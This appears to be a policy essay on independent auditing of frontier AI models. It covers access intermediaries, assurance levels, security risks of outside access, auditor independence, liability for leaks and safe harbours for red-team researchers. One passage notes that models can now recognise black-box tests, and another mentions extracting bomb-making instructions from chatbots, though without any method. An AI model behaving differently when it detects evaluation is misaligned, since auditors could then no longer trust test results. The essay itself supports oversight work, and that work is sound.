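Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that the accord doesn't say who is qualified to audit, what independence means or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could therefore keep the same promise with audits of very different quality. Desai's firm sells accredited audits and would gain from stricter rules, but the gap is clear without relying on Desai's word.

The federal government has also arranged access for itself. An executive order in June set up a voluntary process for vetting the most advanced models for up to a month before release (Newsday (2026)). In September a group of advocates asked the president to publish the framework behind it. In ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), they objected to a confidential process that gives the government priority access. Government testers may learn a lot this way, but the public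 can't tell what they examined.

### Proposals for a mediator

None of these measures creates an access intermediary, although the Commission comes close when it appoints experts. Raji, Xu and colleagues (2022) proposed something similar in *Outsider Oversight*. An oversight board would set standards for auditors and certify them, and a regulator would arrange access for certified auditors. Auditors and companies would not have to negotiate with each other, and companies would not have to judge whether an auditor was trustworthy.

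In 2024 Mozilla, the nonprofit behind the Firefox browser, suggested an access programme mediated by an independent body. Developers would then no longer choose the researchers. But unless the law required developers to take part, a developer could refuse to join, or could withdraw when it disliked the results, as Twitter did with its academic interface.

Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels according to how much an audit can prove. At the lowest, AAL-1, the auditor relies heavily on what the company says and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. At AAL-2, the auditor sees more non-public information and looks at the company as a whole. At AAL-4, the auditor can rule out serious deception by the company. They place the best current practice at AAL-1, recommend that the leading developers reach AAL-2 soon, and think nobody can yet carry out an audit at the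 top two levels.

Even with a perfect intermediary and complete cooperation, an auditor in 2026 could not rule out that a determined developer had fooled it. The levels would still help, because readers of a report marked AAL-1 would know to trust the result only as far as they trust the company.

Security is the subject of Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, a report from the British defence institute RUSI that draws on 39 experts. They list seven risks of letting outsiders in:

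- theft of the model
- reconstruction of its capabilities
- tampering with the model
- ways around its safeguards
- accidental exposure
- stolen or misused log-ins
- access that lasts longer than it should

A matrix then rates how serious each risk is for six kinds of access, from asking questions to handling training data. The report matches the risks with safeguards and says whether the developer, the auditor or both should be responsible for each.

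The RUSI report, from a project Google supported, doesn't cover access by regulators, the one kind that a developer can't simply refuse. It therefore explains how to give auditors access safely once someone has decided to allow it. Raji and colleagues wanted a regulator to make that decision. The regulator could use RUSI's matrix to approve low-risk requests almost automatically and save its experts' time for requests that involve access to the weights.

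### Public body, nonprofit or company?

A public body can have legal powers, and the public can hold it to account through courts and elections, but it may be slow. Under Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act, regulators approved no requests for private data in roughly the first ten months. An intermediary that slow would be worse for auditors than the current system, because a developer could use the delay to avoid scrutiny.

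The intermediary can avoid much of that delay by vetting auditors in advance and publishing a deadline for each kind of decision. Expertise is a harder problem because governments struggle to match developers' salaries. Also, a government that buys models from these developers may not welcome embarrassing findings about them.

Brundage and colleagues favour a nonprofit "auditor of auditors" modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board. Congress created that board in 2002, after the energy company Enron collapsed and its accounts proved false. The board inspects the firms that audit American public companies and can bar them from the work, and a government agency approves its rules. Brundage and colleagues think a similar body for AI could have the government's authority and work at the private sector's pace. They propose that it supervise auditors, but it could also arrange their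 access, since it would already know which auditors were competent.

The Transparency Coalition, which advised lawmakers on the state bills, puts more trust in auditors' concern for their reputation. It notes that one case of fraud can destroy an auditor, as happened to Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen. But Andersen approved Enron's accounts despite that risk. Enron paid it about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other work in 2000, and that income evidently mattered more to Andersen than the risk to its reputation.

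Licensed companies could act as intermediaries and compete on price and speed, as India's account aggregators do. This works when the intermediary only carries sealed requests, but if it also ruled on redactions, developers could choose a lenient one. The market for auditors has the same weakness. *I audit tech companies for a living* (Federal News Network, 2026), a commentary by an auditor, argues that firms that do the work properly need protection from being undercut by firms that don't.

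So a private company could reasonably run the computers, but it should not decide who gets access or what they may publish.

### Who pays and who appoints the auditor?

In Illinois, the developer will choose and pay the auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the payment can't depend on the result. These rules stop the most blatant bribery, but the developer can still hire a different auditor the next year, which gives an auditor who wants to keep the client a reason to be lenient.

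The best evidence on who should choose and pay auditors comes from factory pollution. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories had to hire private auditors to measure their emissions. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) ran an experiment that kept this system for some factories and randomly assigned auditors to others. The assigned auditors were paid a fixed fee from a central pool, and other inspectors repeated some of their measurements. Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories broke the limit for particles in the air, when 59% did. Auditors in the new system were 80% less likely to pass a factory falsely, and the factories they audited reduced their pollution.

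The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much of the effect came from the payment and how much from the repeat measurements. An AI audit is also harder to repeat than a measurement at a chimney. A second auditor would need the same model version, the same documents and a record of what the first one did. This is a good reason for an intermediary to store all three, or at least make sure the developer does.

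A central pool would be easy to finance. An audit that needed ten people for a year at $400,000 each would cost $4 million, excluding computing, which is less than 1% of the revenue of the smallest company that the Illinois law covers. Illinois already makes large developers pay fees that cover the cost of running the Act, according to the local news site The X Radio, so the state could collect audit fees the same way. Taxpayers or charities could pay instead, but legislatures cut budgets, and Facebook's experience with Social Science One suggests that charities lose patience when a company stalls.

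Random appointment is more difficult, because there are too few auditors. An expert in biological weapons can't substitute for an expert in deception, and a team that already knows a developer's systems will find problems faster than a new one. The intermediary could let the developer object to an auditor for a stated reason, such as a recent job at a rival, and then choose from the rest. Brundage and colleagues would keep more of the present market, but they would require standard contracts so that developers can't shop for a favourable auditor. They would also require waiting periods for people who move between developers and auditors.

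Developers could also capture an intermediary without paying it, through the experts it relies on. Illinois requires auditors to have experience of employing specialists in frontier model safety, and many of those specialists have worked for a developer or hope to. Waiting periods help, but a strict one would exclude some of the people who best understand what to look for. A mixed panel might do better, with former employees explaining how the systems work and people from accounting, medicine or aviation safety, who have no AI career to protect, casting most of the votes.

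### Who hears an appeal?

A developer's own board hears appeals in Transluce's pilot, and the accord's board committee would be the natural body to hear them at the other companies. Directors can act quickly and already have the right to see everything. But they also have a duty to the company, so a finding that delays a profitable model gives them a conflict of interest.

A court is far more independent. The publishers suing OpenAI used a court order to obtain data that the company would never have volunteered, but they first had to sue and then argue for years. Auditors can't take this route under the Illinois Act, because lawmakers added a clause saying that it doesn't let private citizens sue. If a developer refuses access, the auditor can complain to the attorney general, describe in the report what it did and didn't review, or resign.

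A specialist panel could combine a court's independence with a board's speed if a law or contract made its rulings binding. It would have to treat the two sides' appeals differently. The panel can correct a wrongful refusal a month later, though the developer may have released the model by then, but it can't undo the disclosure of a secret. It could therefore pause risky access while a developer appeals, but only for a few days, or the developer would appeal everything.

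### Who is liable for a leak?

Frontier models cost so much to develop that a stolen one could be worth more than any audit organisation's total assets. Making the auditor pay for every leak would leave the work to large firms with good insurance, and it would not compensate the developer if a small nonprofit leaked a model, because the nonprofit would go bankrupt. If the developer bore every loss, it would have a strong reason to refuse access. An intermediary that was always liable would become the bottleneck its critics expect, because officials who are penalised for leaks but not for missed dangers will refuse requests.

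RUSI's list of safeguards suggests a better rule, which is that whoever was responsible for the failed safeguard should pay for the loss. If the developer was supposed to end an auditor's access on Friday but the log-in still worked on Monday, the developer should pay. If an auditor lent a colleague a password, the auditor should pay, up to a limit that insurance can cover. Deliberate theft is a matter for the police. Applying this rule requires good records. Some leaks will have no clear cause, and a shared fund could cover those.

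Developers also worry about liability from the audit report itself. Cooley warns that a report can become a roadmap for regulators and that its findings can be used as evidence in a lawsuit. Illinois exempts unredacted reports and working papers held by the state from public records requests, but the exemption doesn't prevent their use in court. A developer advised by cautious lawyers may therefore prefer a narrow audit that finds little.

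To protect developers, the law could reduce penalties for a company that promptly fixed a problem an auditor found, and keep the full penalty for one that ignored the report. This protection is narrower than keeping audit findings out of court, and it seems fairer. If findings were kept out of court, a company could disclose a danger to its auditor, do nothing about it, and leave the people it harmed without their best evidence.

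### The case for voluntary audits

Developers can fairly say that voluntary commitments have moved faster than legislation. Six companies signed the accord in September and have since agreed to hire auditors by the end of December, although the accord set no deadline. Illinois's law will not require an audit until almost 18 months after the governor signed it. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg described the accord as "a start" that the whole industry could agree on, according to The Hitavada's *Tech giants vow to safeguard ‘super intelligence’* (2026). Auditors are also still learning how to do this work. A law written in 2024 might have required black-box tests that models can now recognise, and legislatures are slow to correct such mistakes.

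The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed California's laws because they could create separate rules for one state while national and international standards were still developing. If ten states each required a different audit, the few competent auditors would spend their time on paperwork. A single national law would avoid this problem, so the objection is a poor argument for having no law at all.

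Not all developers want to keep audits voluntary. OpenAI supported both of California's laws and asked Congress for mandatory national safety requirements. The accord says it may eventually make sense to turn its measures into law. A careful developer has some reason to want audits required by law, since otherwise it bears the expense and embarrassment of honest audits while a careless rival avoids them.

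The main reason to doubt that AI developers will keep their promises is the history of social media, where companies gave researchers access when it suited them and several later withdrew it. AI developers made their promises a few months after a frightening accident, while the public was watching. Those promises will be tested when an audit threatens to delay an important release.

### Audits that prove too little

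An official intermediary could make a weak audit look strong. If a state registry lists the auditor and a respected nonprofit arranged the access, customers may assume that someone checked the whole model, even if the auditor saw only three documents and one version of the model. Desai makes a similar point about favourable reports with a narrow scope.

Assurance levels would reduce this risk if the intermediary assigned them based on what the auditor saw and published them with the report. It could also publish the requests the developer refused. Brundage and colleagues want findings to expire automatically when the conditions behind them change, so that a company can't advertise last year's audit of a model it has since retrained. But many customers will read only the word "audited". An intermediary must be willing to say that an audit was too thin to support any conclusion, and to remove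 auditors who repeatedly produce such audits.

### Protecting researchers whom nobody invited

Any system that approves auditors will exclude some, and those may be the harshest critics. A developer could describe a researcher who publishes embarrassing results as careless with confidential information, and a cautious intermediary might agree. Published criteria and a right of appeal would help, but a critic with few resources may not bother to apply.

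The alternative is a safe harbour, a legal promise that researchers acting in good faith will not lose their accounts or be sued. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) proposed one in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, the paper behind an open letter that more than 350 people signed. Europe's Code of Practice contains a limited version. Signatories promise not to retaliate against the outside evaluators they give access to after release, if the evaluators avoid users' private data, don't endanger the public and follow the company's rules for reporting weaknesses. It is unclear whether this protects researchers the company didn't select.

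Developers worry that criminals would claim to be researchers. Brundage and colleagues would protect only those who follow established good practice and leave people liable for harm they cause. That seems reasonable, because someone who finds a way to get bomb-making instructions out of a chatbot and reports the method privately behaves very differently from someone who posts it online.

A safe harbour costs almost nothing, needs no committee and can't be captured, so legislators could pass one before resolving the harder questions about intermediaries. It would let researchers test the public version of a model as aggressively as they like, but it wouldn't give them access to the training data, the incident records or the model that only the developer's staff use.
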